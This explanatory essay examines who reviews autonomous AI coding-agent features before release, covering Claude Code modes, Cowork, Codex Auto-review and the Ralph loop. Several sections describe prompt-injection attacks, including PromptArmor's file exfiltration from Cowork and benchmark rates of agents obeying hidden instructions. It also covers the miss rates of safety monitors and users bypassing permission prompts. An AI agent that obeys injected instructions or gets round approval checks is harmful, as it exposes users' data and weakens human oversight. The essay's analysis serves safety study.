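# Who reviews autonomous AI features before they reach most users

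## Agent features, release stages and possible reviewers

An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. To fix a bug, a coding agent reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. An agent can do harm directly, by deleting files or sending an email, while a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if a person acts on it. Makers of coding agents therefore began with cautious settings, under which the agent asks a person for approval before most steps that have consequences. They have since added autonomy features, which let an agent do more, or run longer, without approval. Some of these features began as tricks users had worked out themselves. Who looks at such a feature before most users have it, and who could hold it back, depends on how companies build and release agents.

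No sharp line separates an agent from a chatbot with a few extra features. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of thirty deployed products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required an agent to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal, act on its surroundings and cope with loosely specified tasks. In practice, they looked for at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions, write access to a computer and a choice of tools.

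### Model and harness

The model is the trained network, such as Claude or GPT, that takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a model on its own has no memory between calls and cannot run anything. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and permission rules.

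*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole system as *S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*), for model, harness and environment. At each turn, the harness collects the information the model needs about the environment and the work so far. The model returns text and perhaps a request for an action, such as running a command. The harness checks the request against its rules and, if they allow it, carries out the action. The environment changes, and the loop starts again. A permission prompt, which asks the user to approve one action, is part of the checking step. A vendor can remove the prompt, or hand the decision to another program, without changing the model.

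Some writers use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the program that runs the loop. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses one term for the whole layer because the running program keeps rebuilding the instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and adds that a test of "an agent" tests the harness and the model together.

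In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the harness strongly affects how long the model works without interruption. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. A developer who leaves a job running may return to a prompt that appeared in the second minute. With the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which turns off permission prompts (bypass mode), the same model can work on the same job for hours with almost no interruptions. Auto mode is an intermediate option in which a second model, a classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place.

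Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for its sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses that commands can reach, and its approval policy, which determines when it asks for permission. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists three common approval policies: Codex asks before any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to cross the sandbox boundary, or never asks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise places approval checkpoints in the harness and treats them as what governs an agent's autonomy.

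A feature can change the risk while the model stays the same. Anthropic's auto mode, released in March 2026, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which customers already had. Earlier tests of those models under the old permission rules could not have covered the new rules.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences by running six models in three harnesses on 128 simulated office and software tasks. Each task contained a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in content the agent reads and meant to divert it from the user's task. GLM-5.2 carried out the hidden instruction in 12.6% of runs in the harness Nanobot, 23.8% in Hermes and 54.7% in OpenClaw. It finished the user's task in more than 92% of runs in all three, so the lower rates were not the result of inaction. The models' safety ranking also varied by harness, with MiniMax M3 safer than GLM-5.2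 in OpenClaw but less safe in Nanobot.

The three harnesses differ in many ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of permission rules. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, did the grading. An agent that does little will also look safe on any test that counts only harm. In the *Boiling the Frog* benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 made the unsafe change in only 3.8% of cases when it ran through Codex, but it also did less of the harmless work.

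### Release stages

Companies usually release a feature to a small group first, then to larger ones. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu says that Anthropic gives a new feature to all staff and some early customers, then releases it to everyone once enough of them keep using it. Vendors publish names for the later stages. The table draws on Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features*, OpenAI's *Feature Maturity*, which covers Codex, and Google Cloud's *LaunchStage*, which applies across Google's cloud products. Some stages correspond only roughly between vendors.

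| Stage | Who has the feature | Nearest published label |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use | The vendor's employees | Google Cloud: prelaunch |
| Selected customers | Testers and firms that the vendor admits | Google Cloud: early access, alpha |
| Research preview | Users, often on some plans only, who get a warning that the feature is unfinished | Anthropic: research preview; OpenAI: experimental |
| Opt-in feature | Anyone who switches it on | Beta at all three, then "stable" or "generally available" |
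| Default | Everyone who does not switch it off | None |

These labels describe how finished a feature is and how much support it gets. OpenAI calls a Codex feature stable when its behaviour stays consistent over time, and warns users that they try experimental features at their own risk. Engineers have settled the significant design issues by the time a Google Cloud feature reaches alpha. None of the three companies' definitions mentions a safety test or a person who must approve the next stage. The companies may well run such tests, but readers cannot tell from the label. A preview does not always lead to a full release, and Anthropic removes some features that do not work out.

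The last row of the table has no label, but it matters most for the number of people exposed. When a terminal session starts, Claude Code takes its permission mode from a start-up flag if there is one, then from a settings file, and only then from the built-in default. The default therefore applies whenever nobody has chosen a mode. Suppose that a product has a million users and that one in twenty ever changes a given setting (both figures are invented). A feature controlled by that setting would reach 50,000 people as an opt-in and 950,000 as a default, and the code can be identical in both cases. People who opt in went looking for the feature and probably know something about what it does, while many of those who get it by default will not have noticed a change.

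### From workaround to official feature

Some autonomy features seem to start with users who grow tired of a limit and build a workaround, which then spreads. The vendor notices and ships an official version, usually with some safeguards added, and may later make it the default.

Codex went through most of these steps. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how frequent approval requests drove users to Full Access mode, an OpenAI setting in which the sandbox blocks nothing. Others wrote exceptions to the rules. The paper reports that in OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", and a Python command can do nearly anything. In April 2026 OpenAI released Auto-review, in which a separate agent decides on requests to cross the sandbox boundary, but *Sandbox*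 lists the human user as the default reviewer of such requests.

This origin affects review in two ways. A workaround has no release date, so nobody examines it before release. The official version is then easy to compare with the workaround, which makes it look good. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as "a safer long-running alternative" to the flag that skips permissions. That comparison is right for users who would otherwise skip every check but wrong for those who had been reading the prompts, and a default applies to both groups.

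One objection to approval requests is that few people read them. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant requests lead to habitual, superficial consent, known as approval fatigue. Trębacz and colleagues also list tired approvals among the risks of relying on such requests. They would ask for a person's attention just before steps that are hard to reverse. Whether an automatic check improves on a person depends on how often each catches bad actions, which has to be measured.

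### How testers score a safeguard

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, in order to find its weaknesses. For a check that approves or blocks actions, testers can report the miss rate, which is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless actions it blocks. Neither rate is very useful alone, since a check that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero.

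OpenAI's figures for Auto-review depend heavily on which cases are included. On synthetic prompt injections that tried to run remote code, expose secrets or upload data, the reviewer agent denied 99.3%, a miss rate of 0.7%. When Trębacz and colleagues added the remaining categories, including destructive deletions and tampering with data, the share denied fell to 90.2%, making the miss rate 9.8%, fourteen times as high. The team says the agent rated most of the extra misses as not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. That may be right, but an outsider who sees only the first figure cannot assess this explanation.

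The false-alarm rate is less certain. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, which suggests a rate of about 0.9%. This estimate assumes that the users were right each time, but approval fatigue may have led them to approve requests they should have rejected.

People outside a company often learn such numbers from a system card, a document in which a developer reports the tests and risks of a model or product at release. A model's card does not have to cover a harness feature released months later.

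### Who could review a feature

The product team sees the most, including the code, the usage data and colleagues' complaints. It can also delay a feature's release. Wu told Willison that Anthropic has an internal standard for active users and retention, the share of people who keep using a feature. That standard measures whether people like the feature. A setting that removes interruptions could easily meet it even if the setting were unsafe, so a team that cares about safety needs a second test. Wu said the company's alignment and safeguards teams took part in the work on auto mode, as did commissioned outside red-teamers.

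A vendor's safety and security staff can examine unreleased products and watch how employees use them, but their power to delay a release depends on the company's own rules. According to OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments, a Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and makes recommendations to the leadership, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until the company resolves safety concerns. The update describes the committee's remit as "major model releases", and OpenAI's earlier announcement of the committee refers to "model launches". A new approval setting on an existing model does not obviously count as either. The strongest written power to stop a release therefore applies to models, although much of the risk described above comes from the harness.

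Paid outside testers see what their contract allows, which may include a version the public does not yet have. They can report a flaw, but the vendor decides whether to wait for a fix unless the contract specifies otherwise.

Government institutes see the systems that companies agree to show them. In the United States, a June 2026 order created a voluntary 30-day review window for the most cyber-capable models but gave no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House settled a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, so outsiders could not check whether it covers product features. The Commerce Department's institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards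 for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also faces doubts about its independence. Its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

Regulators see what the law requires vendors to file and whatever they can demand in an investigation. They can delay a feature only where a law sets a condition for its release or lets them suspend it.

Independent researchers mostly start after release, with the public product and its documentation. They cannot delay the release, though a flaw they publish may force a repair. They can also see some controls more easily than others. Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 public papers and documents about agents for evidence of each kind of control. Forty showed clearly how the agent's tools worked, but only six showed where a person or rule could step in, and four showed whether the check on the result was independent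 of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources rich in technical detail, so ordinary product pages may reveal less, but companies may also have controls that they do not describe.

Business customers can see how an agent behaves on their own systems and can delay a feature for their staff. An administrator can turn off Claude Code's auto mode for a whole organisation. OpenAI publishes a sample Codex configuration that limits employees to two sandbox modes, which rules out full access. These controls protect only the organisation that uses them, and someone there has to know that the feature exists.

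Users see the prompts, the results and often a short summary of many steps. They can refuse a feature or switch it off, and their complaints may shape the next version, but they cannot keep it from reaching other people. An agent's actions may also affect people who don't use it. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. That passenger never saw a permission prompt and may have no record of what the agent did.

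## Claude Code habits that became features, and the release of Cowork

Anthropic deliberately turns users' workarounds into features. Boris Cherny, the engineer who created Claude Code, looks for things people already do awkwardly and builds them into the product, which he calls serving "latent demand". In a February 2026 interview on Lenny's Podcast, published as Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*, he gave an example from Facebook, whose parent company he used to work for. In 2016 staff there noticed that about 40% of the posts in Facebook groups came from people buying and selling things. Nobody had designed groups for that, so the company built Marketplace. *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It*, an interview that Cherny and Cat Wu gave Shipper (2026), describes latent demand as a "really old idea in product".

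Cherny said more bluntly on Y Combinator's podcast Lightcone (2026) that people only do what they already do, so a product should make that easier. He applies the same rule to the model. When he gave an early prototype access to a command line and asked what music he was listening to, it wrote a small script to look up the song in his music player, which he hadn't thought it could do. He now advises developers to watch which tools a model tries to use and to supply them. For a model, this rule amounts to an argument for autonomy, since permission prompts interrupt what it is trying to do.

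### CLAUDE.md and plan mode

CLAUDE.md is a text file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it starts work. The feature began with early users at Anthropic who kept their own files of notes for the model and told it to read them. The Claude Code team now shares one such file and edits it several times a week. When Cherny sees an avoidable mistake in a colleague's code, he has Claude add a rule against it.

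Cherny's personal file has two lines. In one, he tells Claude to set each proposed code change to merge as soon as a colleague accepts it. In the other, he tells Claude to post the change in a channel where colleagues give quick approvals. Neither line alters a permission rule, and a colleague still has to accept each change, but Cherny doesn't have to come back to it once Claude has finished. Users can thus reduce their own part in the work with a plain English instruction that Anthropic has no occasion to review.

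Cherny built plan mode after he kept seeing similar requests in public bug reports and an internal feedback channel. Users were telling Claude to think an idea through, or to write a specification, without writing any code yet. He told Lightcone that he built the mode in about 30 minutes at around ten one Sunday night and shipped it that night, so users had it on Monday morning. By his account, plan mode only adds one sentence to the model's instructions, asking it not to code. The user reads the plan, asks for changes if necessary, and then lets Claude carry it out.

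A release that fast leaves no time for a staff trial, but perhaps this one didn't need a trial, because the agent does less in plan mode than it otherwise would. If the model ignored the extra sentence, a user with the default settings would still get the usual permission prompts.

People later began to use plan mode differently. Cherny used to watch Claude both before and after it had a plan, because it could go off course while carrying the plan out. With Opus 4.6, he says, a good plan is almost always enough. He starts about 80% of his sessions in plan mode, and while Claude drafts one plan, he opens another tab and starts the next. For him, approving the plan at the start has largely replaced supervising the work. This happened because the models improved, while plan mode itself stayed the same, so even a careful review on release day would have missed it. Claude Code can now also enter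 plan mode by itself, and the team is trying to make it do so when a person would. Cherny expects the mode to disappear eventually.

Business scholars studied this route from user to product decades before AI agents existed. In *Lead Users* (1986), Eric von Hippel of MIT described people who have a need months or years before most of the market does and who stand to gain a lot from a solution. They often build one themselves before any manufacturer does. The engineers who kept notes for Claude in 2024 fit this description well.

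Von Hippel proposed a method in four steps: find an important trend, find the users who are ahead on it, study their needs, and work out how far those needs apply to the wider market. Cherny's principle covers the first three fairly well. Von Hippel included the fourth because, as he warned, early adopters differ from the people who follow them. An engineer who writes a workaround usually has some idea how it can fail and how to repair the damage. Once the vendor has turned it into a button, many of the people who press it won't know either of those things. Von Hippel was asking whether later customers would want the product, but for an agent feature somebody also has to ask whether they can use it safely.

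### The in-house gate

By July 2026 Anthropic had a more regular procedure than the one that produced plan mode. Wu, the product lead for Claude Code, and her colleague Thariq Shihipar described it in their conversation with Willison. Staff and early customers try a feature, which must meet a bar for active use and retention. Wu said every engineer knows the bar, but she didn't give the figures. She thinks it also makes features more polished, because people abandon unfinished ones.

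Anthropic reviews the code separately. The most critical parts of Claude Code have code owners, engineers who must approve any change to their part. One such part is the system prompt, the standing instructions Anthropic gives the model. An automated reviewer built on Claude checks every change, and for some outer layers of the product it is now the only reviewer. That appears to be a recent step, because in February Cherny told Lenny's Podcast that a person still looked at the code after the automated review, and that only throwaway prototypes could skip the human review.

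Wu said this took the team more than six months. The team let the automated reviewer work alone only on files where it had been catching every issue. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds the change to a test set so that later versions of the reviewer don't miss the same kind of problem.

That is a sensible way to build trust, but "every issue" can only include issues that somebody eventually noticed. Cherny says Claude also writes all of Claude Code's code, and an author and a reviewer that are versions of the same model may overlook the same things. Code review checks whether a change works as its author intended. Somebody still has to judge whether the intended feature gives an agent too much freedom, and neither Wu nor Shihipar mentioned a person who must decide that for each release.

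Claude Code also changes so fast that any review soon goes out of date. Cherny told Lightcone that no part of it had existed six months earlier, and that the team removes tools and adds new ones every couple of weeks. Most of the software an outside tester examined in January would have been gone by the summer. A group of agents built one feature, plugins, over a weekend with hardly any human involvement.

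Even the people who review features before release cannot always predict what users will do with them. Wu's example of a surprise success is remote control, which connects a phone or web browser to a Claude Code session on the user's own computer. She saw little need for it because she starts her own tasks from her phone and lets them run in the cloud. After the rollout, many people told her that every night they plug in their laptop, open several remote sessions, lock the screen and direct Claude from the couch. The team is now building on that habit.

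If the product lead didn't foresee this, a safety reviewer probably wouldn't have either. The routine matters for safety because the person in charge is now away from the machine, following several sessions on a small screen. Anthropic has launched a "trusted devices" option for remote-control users who want more protection. In November 2026, Weizman criticised the design in *ThisBash Escape* because it lets the web direct an agent on someone's computer.

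### What a retention bar measures

Retention is good evidence that a feature is useful, and better evidence than asking people whether they like it. But harm lowers retention only if it is frequent and users both notice it and blame the feature.

A staff trial can miss rare but serious failures, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 600 employees each use a new feature in five sessions a week for four weeks, or 12,000 sessions in total, and the feature causes a serious loss once in every 50,000 sessions. The expected number of losses during the trial is 12,000 / 50,000 = 0.24, and the chance of seeing none is about e^(−0.24), or 79%. If a million people then used the feature just as often, it would cause about 100 serious losses a week. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the 600 employees would need about 150,000 sessions without a loss, which would take them 50 weeks.

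This calculation makes the trial look better than it is, because it assumes that staff face the same dangers as the public. Anthropic's employees know the product unusually well, and attackers who plant prompt injections have more reason to target a product once many people use it. A theft also may not affect retention, since people who don't know someone took their files have no reason to stop using the feature.

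Staff trials can also miss things that users dislike. Claude Code used to name each file it read, but the team replaced the names with a short summary of how many files it had read. Cherny told Lightcone that staff used the new version for about a month, after which outside users objected that they wanted to see the details. Staff had apparently not raised this complaint, or not strongly enough. Cherny added a verbose mode, but users still weren't satisfied, and the team kept revising it. The complaint was about oversight, since someone who cannot see which files an agent is opening has less chance of stopping it early.

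Wu and Shihipar also described safety work unrelated to retention. Anthropic wrote thousands of test cases for auto mode, which staff had used since January 2026, and its outside testers built environments containing hidden instructions and malicious inputs. Wu said the team had dealt with every problem those testers found, but that auto mode doesn't catch everything. Anthropic also lets agents that run remotely use a password or key without holding it, because the software inserts the credential as each request goes out.

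These measures differ in kind from a count of returning users, and they suggest that Anthropic knows the bar isn't enough for a feature that removes human approval. But auto mode is an obvious candidate for such work, and neither speaker said how the company decides which other features need it. Remote control and the shortened file display both changed how closely people watch the agent, and a product team could easily see either as just a convenience.

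### How Cowork came about

Cowork began with people using Claude Code for work other than programming. In May 2025, Cherny found a data scientist at the office running database queries in a terminal, the text window in which Claude Code then ran. Other people were using it to grow tomato plants, analyse their genome or recover wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive. One person installed it to prepare tax returns, according to Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*. Cherny took the trouble these users went to as a sign that they needed their own product.

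A small team put Claude Code into Anthropic's desktop app, behind a graphical interface, in about ten days. Claude Code wrote all of the code. Cherny told Lightcone that the underlying agent is the same. For less technical users, the team added protections against deletion, many permission prompts and a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that keeps the agent's code separate from the real computer.

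Anthropic released Cowork on 12 January 2026 as a research preview. At first, only Mac users on the Max plans, at $100 or $200 a month, could try it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*). On the same day, Willison (2026), in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*, repeated his earlier point that Claude Code was a general agent disguised as a developer tool. On that view, Cowork mainly changed who would use the agent.

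In its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic promised that Claude could read and edit only what a user had given it access to, and that it would ask before any significant action. The company also warned that Claude could delete files if told to and might misinterpret an instruction. It wrote that it had built sophisticated defences against prompt injection, but that the whole industry was still working on agent safety. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), a support page listed further precautions for users: avoiding giving Cowork access to sensitive files, limiting it to trusted websites, and watching for suspicious actions that might be signs of prompt injection.

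Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that a document with hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's private files to an attacker without asking for approval.

The underlying flaw was older than Cowork. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported it to Anthropic on 25 October 2025, as Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* recounts. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope. Five days later the company confirmed that such data theft was in scope and blamed the earlier decision on a "process hiccup". Rehberger's post records no fix. His finding concerned Code Interpreter, the tool the Claude chatbot uses to run code, although some news reports placed it in Claude Code.

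PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had known of the risk and left users to deal with it. Anthropic told people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops, where many people keep such files. PromptArmor also agreed with Willison that it was unfair to ask people who aren't programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection. This is a good objection, because users can follow that advice only if they can recognise an attack, and PromptArmor had hidden its instructions so well that someone reading the document would almost certainly miss them.

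Anthropic at first stressed the user's responsibility for monitoring the agent. It then confirmed that it planned to change Cowork's virtual machine to limit access to sensitive files and alter the connection the attack had used, according to Apostol (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was giving more people access to Cowork. It added Pro subscribers, who pay $20 a month, on 16 January, two days after PromptArmor's report, and Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January. By 10 February, customers on every paid plan could use Cowork on Windows as well as the Mac, though Anthropic still called it a research preview. In July, SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) covered another reported weakness in Cowork's isolation. Anthropic does not consider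 it a security issue because an attacker would already have to be running code on the computer.

### Early release as a way to study safety

Cherny defends early release on safety grounds. He told Lenny's Podcast that Anthropic studies safety in three layers. Researchers first examine the model itself, through work on alignment (getting it to act as people intend) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside the network). They then run evaluations, which test the model under laboratory conditions. Finally, they observe how the model behaves in real use, which requires a release.

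By his account, staff used Claude Code for four or five months before its release because Anthropic wasn't sure it was safe, and the company then released it early to study safety outside the laboratory. He said Cowork had looked good in the alignment work and the evaluations, but Anthropic called it a "research preview" because the company still had to make sure it was safe in the real world.

This argument has some merit. Real users bring files, requests and misunderstandings that no test writer would think of, and Anthropic could hardly learn how office workers handle an agent by watching its own engineers. But the argument depends on keeping failures small. In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Anthropic divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. The company argues that holding back useful agents sacrifices more benefit as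 they improve, so engineers should concentrate on capping the damage. If the agent's environment contains failures, a developer can learn from them in real use without much harm.

PromptArmor traced the problem in Cowork to flaws in the isolation of the environment where Claude runs code. Better model behaviour would have made an attack harder, but PromptArmor also extracted customer data through Opus 4.5, a model known for resisting prompt injection better than the smaller one in its main demonstration. A model can do well in alignment work and evaluations while the software around it is vulnerable. This problem called for an ordinary security review of that software, which Cherny's three layers don't include, though Anthropic may well do it.

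Rehberger had reported the flaw in October, so no one had to release Cowork to discover it. Before the launch, someone could have tested the new product for each known weakness in Claude's code-running tools. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* questioned whether security had received enough attention in such a quick build. The ten-day build cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had accepted Rehberger's report more than ten weeks before the launch.

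In Anthropic's favour, the release let outsiders attack the finished product and led to a promise of changes within days. PromptArmor used its own files in the demonstration and reported no theft from a real user. Still, it found the problem by attacking Cowork on purpose. Observing ordinary use is good at showing what happens often, but a rare theft that looks like normal activity could go unnoticed for a long time.

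Anthropic's explanation at launch also differed from Cherny's. The company wrote in the announcement that it was releasing Cowork early to learn what people would use it for and how they thought it could be better. In that passage, it mentioned safety as something it would keep improving. Both motives can be real, but a company that wants product ideas gains from adding users quickly, while one studying a possible danger should keep the group small until it has some results. Anthropic extended Cowork to a much cheaper plan after four days, which fits the product motive better. Its published updates don't describe any test that Cowork had to pass before each expansion.

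Anthropic had nearly a year of public experience with Claude Code, which is relevant because Cowork runs the same agent. But most of that experience came from people who could read the commands on their screens. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that technically skilled users know how to isolate an agent or avoid risky connections, and that Cowork's intended users generally don't. Von Hippel warned about this difference between early and later users.

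In a bulletin of 13 April 2026, described in MacSouverain's *Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026), France's national cyber-incident team, CERT-FR, advised against autonomous personal assistants on work computers until the products were stable and proven. The advice covers Cowork but does not name Claude Code. It protects the organisations that follow it, but if Cherny is right that some dangers appear only in real use, other people will have to use the products before they are proven.

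## The Ralph loop, from shell script to official plugin

The Ralph loop keeps a coding agent working after it would normally stop. Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer in Australia, created it in 2025 as a one-line script and named it after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons* who is dim but never gives up. By the end of that year, Anthropic had made it an official plugin for Claude Code. It is an example of latent demand from outside the company. By late May 2026, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both had similar commands built in.

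Accounts of when the Ralph loop began differ. Sawers (2026), in *Unpacking the ‘unpossible’ AI coding logic of Ralph Wiggum*, and VentureBeat both give May 2025. Huntley says in an interview, *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, that he came up with the method in February 2025 and named it months later at a San Francisco meetup. In *A Brief History of Ralph* (2026), Dex Horthy, who runs the software company HumanLayer and saw Huntley's talk at the meetup, dates the meetup to 19 June and Huntley's blog post about the technique to July. This order fits the post, *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, in which Huntley mentions having already taught people the technique in San Francisco. July is therefore the best date for the post, although he has edited it since.

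### The shell loop

In its simplest form the technique is one line in a terminal: `while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`. The shell, the program that runs typed commands, reads a file of instructions, hands it to the agent, waits for the agent to finish and then does the same again, for ever. One round goes like this:

1. The shell starts the agent and gives it `PROMPT.md`.
2. The agent reads the project's specifications and a to-do list, `fix_plan.md`, both of which are files on disk.
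3. It picks the item it considers most important and writes the code.
4. It runs the tests for that code. If they pass, it updates the list, saves the change in the project's version history and uploads it.
5. It exits, and the shell starts a new agent with the same prompt.

The new agent has no memory of earlier rounds and has to work out from the files what has already happened. Huntley wants this because of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. He puts the usable part at about 170,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and finds that results get worse as it fills, so he asks for one item per round. He admits this is wasteful, since every agent has to reread the specifications.

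Tests and other automatic checks reject bad code, and a person watches for patterns of failure. Huntley's agents sometimes missed existing functions when searching the code and wrote them again, so he added a line telling them not to assume a function was missing. They also tended to write placeholders that compiled but did little. He warns users that they will sometimes wake up to a project that no longer compiles, and he would not use the technique on an existing code base.

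The line of shell script has no stopping condition and does not limit what the agent may do. Huntley's prompt instructs the agent to upload its changes and to edit `AGENT.md`, which later agents read to learn how to build and run the project. A mistake in that file can therefore remain after the agent that made it has finished. Unattended loops often rely on bypass mode because nobody is there to answer permission prompts.

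### The plugin

Anthropic's version runs inside a single Claude Code session and uses a stop hook, a script that Claude Code runs whenever the agent tries to finish. The user types `/ralph-loop` with a task, a completion phrase such as "DONE" and, optionally, a maximum number of rounds. The plugin stores these in a file with a count of the rounds so far, according to *The Ralph Wiggum Plugin*. When Claude tries to stop, the hook checks for the completion phrase. If the phrase is missing and rounds remain, the hook blocks the exit and sends the same prompt again.

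A small job shows how the versions differ. Sawers describes how Chris Tate, a developer at the software company Vercel, used a loop to move a project between two JavaScript testing tools, from Jest to Vitest. Suppose such a project has eight test files, and the prompt tells the agent to convert the next file on a list, run the tests and tick the file off. Suppose also, for illustration, that reading the instructions and the list takes 10,000 tokens and converting a file takes 25,000.

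In the shell loop, every agent starts empty and ends at about 35,000 tokens, so the eighth file gets the same conditions as the first. After the eighth file, the shell keeps starting agents that have nothing to do until someone stops it. In the plugin, the conversation grows to 10,000 + 25,000*n* tokens after *n* files. It reaches 160,000 after six files and would reach 185,000 after seven, which is above Huntley's usable limit, so Claude Code must compact the conversation by replacing older parts with a summary. But once all eight files are done, Claude prints the phrase and the loop ends.

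The plugin reads the instructions once instead of eight times, but that may not save money. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model at every step, and the plugin's conversation is much longer.

Keeping the context helps when the agent gets stuck. If a bug elsewhere makes the fifth file's tests fail, a new agent may repeat a failed fix unless the previous agent left a note about it. An agent with the whole conversation can see what it has tried. But it can also carry a misunderstanding from one file to the next. A prompt injection that the agent reads in round three also stays in the plugin's conversation, while in the shell loop it is gone from the context by round four unless the agent copied it into a file.

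Neither version checks the work itself. The plugin's hook checks only for an exact match with the phrase, so Claude can end the loop by printing "DONE" even if it has written only placeholders. Tate's checks were better because they required the tests to pass, the new configuration file to exist, and every trace of Jest to be gone. He also capped the rounds, the tokens and the cost.

### Huntley's objection

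Soon after the plugin came out, Huntley said on YouTube that people might try it and conclude "that's not it". His main complaint was compaction, which he called "the devil". The summary it produces can leave out the specification that was keeping the agent on course, and the agent then makes something up.

This is a fair criticism of long jobs, but the plugin protects the prompt itself because the hook resends it in full every round. What Claude read from other files is still at risk. A user can reduce that risk by telling Claude in the prompt to reread the specification each round, though this fills the context window sooner.

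Horthy agreed with Huntley that the plugin missed the point of the loop, which Horthy saw as splitting work into small pieces with independent contexts. He also complained that the plugin failed in cryptic ways unless he turned off permission prompts, that its hook affected every Claude session in the same folder, and that deleting the plugin's file to stop the loop broke Claude in that folder until he disabled the plugin.

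Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered either man publicly. Other developers responded by building what Huntley wanted. One example, wiggum.sh, keeps the `/ralph-loop` command but starts a new agent for each round.

Huntley also objected to treating the loop as a finished product. "You really want to babysit this thing," he said. It is less clear how closely he watches his own loops. In *everything is a ralph loop*, from January 2026, he tells readers to watch the loop, then describes running one while working as a DJ. In the interview he says that his agents have full administrator rights on a dedicated machine and that he doesn't review their code, which goes live in under 30 seconds. He acknowledges that an agent could delete a database, and says an engineer should prevent this, for instance by not giving the agent a password that lets it change the data. That is sound advice, but it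 only helps users who think of the danger beforehand.

### How it spread, and what people claimed for it

About 15 people saw Huntley's talk in June 2025. The technique went viral in the last weeks of the year, after the plugin appeared. The plugin's page, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, showed 196,527 installs in March 2026 and exactly the same number in December, so the counter has probably stopped. Installs also don't measure how often people ran a loop, or for how long. An unofficial version by the developer Ryan Carson, which gives each round a fresh context, had 17,715 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub by April, according to Vibed Lab's *snarktank/ralph*.

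Stories of cheap overnight work helped the Ralph loop spread. In the plugin's README (its introductory text, mirrored on GitCode), Anthropic lists as "Real-World Results" a $50,000 contract completed for $297 in model fees and six code repositories generated overnight at a hackathon. These are anecdotes, and the $297 leaves out the engineer's time. The README also includes no evidence of how good the software was or how many similar attempts failed.

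Huntley's best-known project is CURSED, a programming language whose keywords are Gen Z slang. It took three months, according to Willison (2025) in *I ran Claude in a loop for three months*. While the project was under way, Huntley described the repository as full of garbage and temporary files.

Horthy's record is more useful because he includes his failures. He had one loop write specifications for a productivity tool and another build it. He read neither the specifications nor the code, and the tool "sucked". His colleagues liked the result of a six-hour loop that tidied up a company's interface code, but they never merged it because other changes had made it outdated. He now prefers one small change a night. He also reports Huntley's observation that a loop left running too long starts adding things nobody asked for, such as encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

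### Built-in goal commands

OpenAI was first to build the idea into its agent. On 30 April 2026 it released a version of Codex with a `/goal` command, which Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called OpenAI's "own version of the Ralph loop". Claude Code added a command of the same name on 11 May. On 21 May OpenAI announced that `/goal` was no longer experimental and that Codex would work towards a goal "even across hours or days" (gihyo.jp, 2026). The command then became available by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Goal Mode*). Users still have to type it, so this default exposes far fewer people than a change to the permission settings would.

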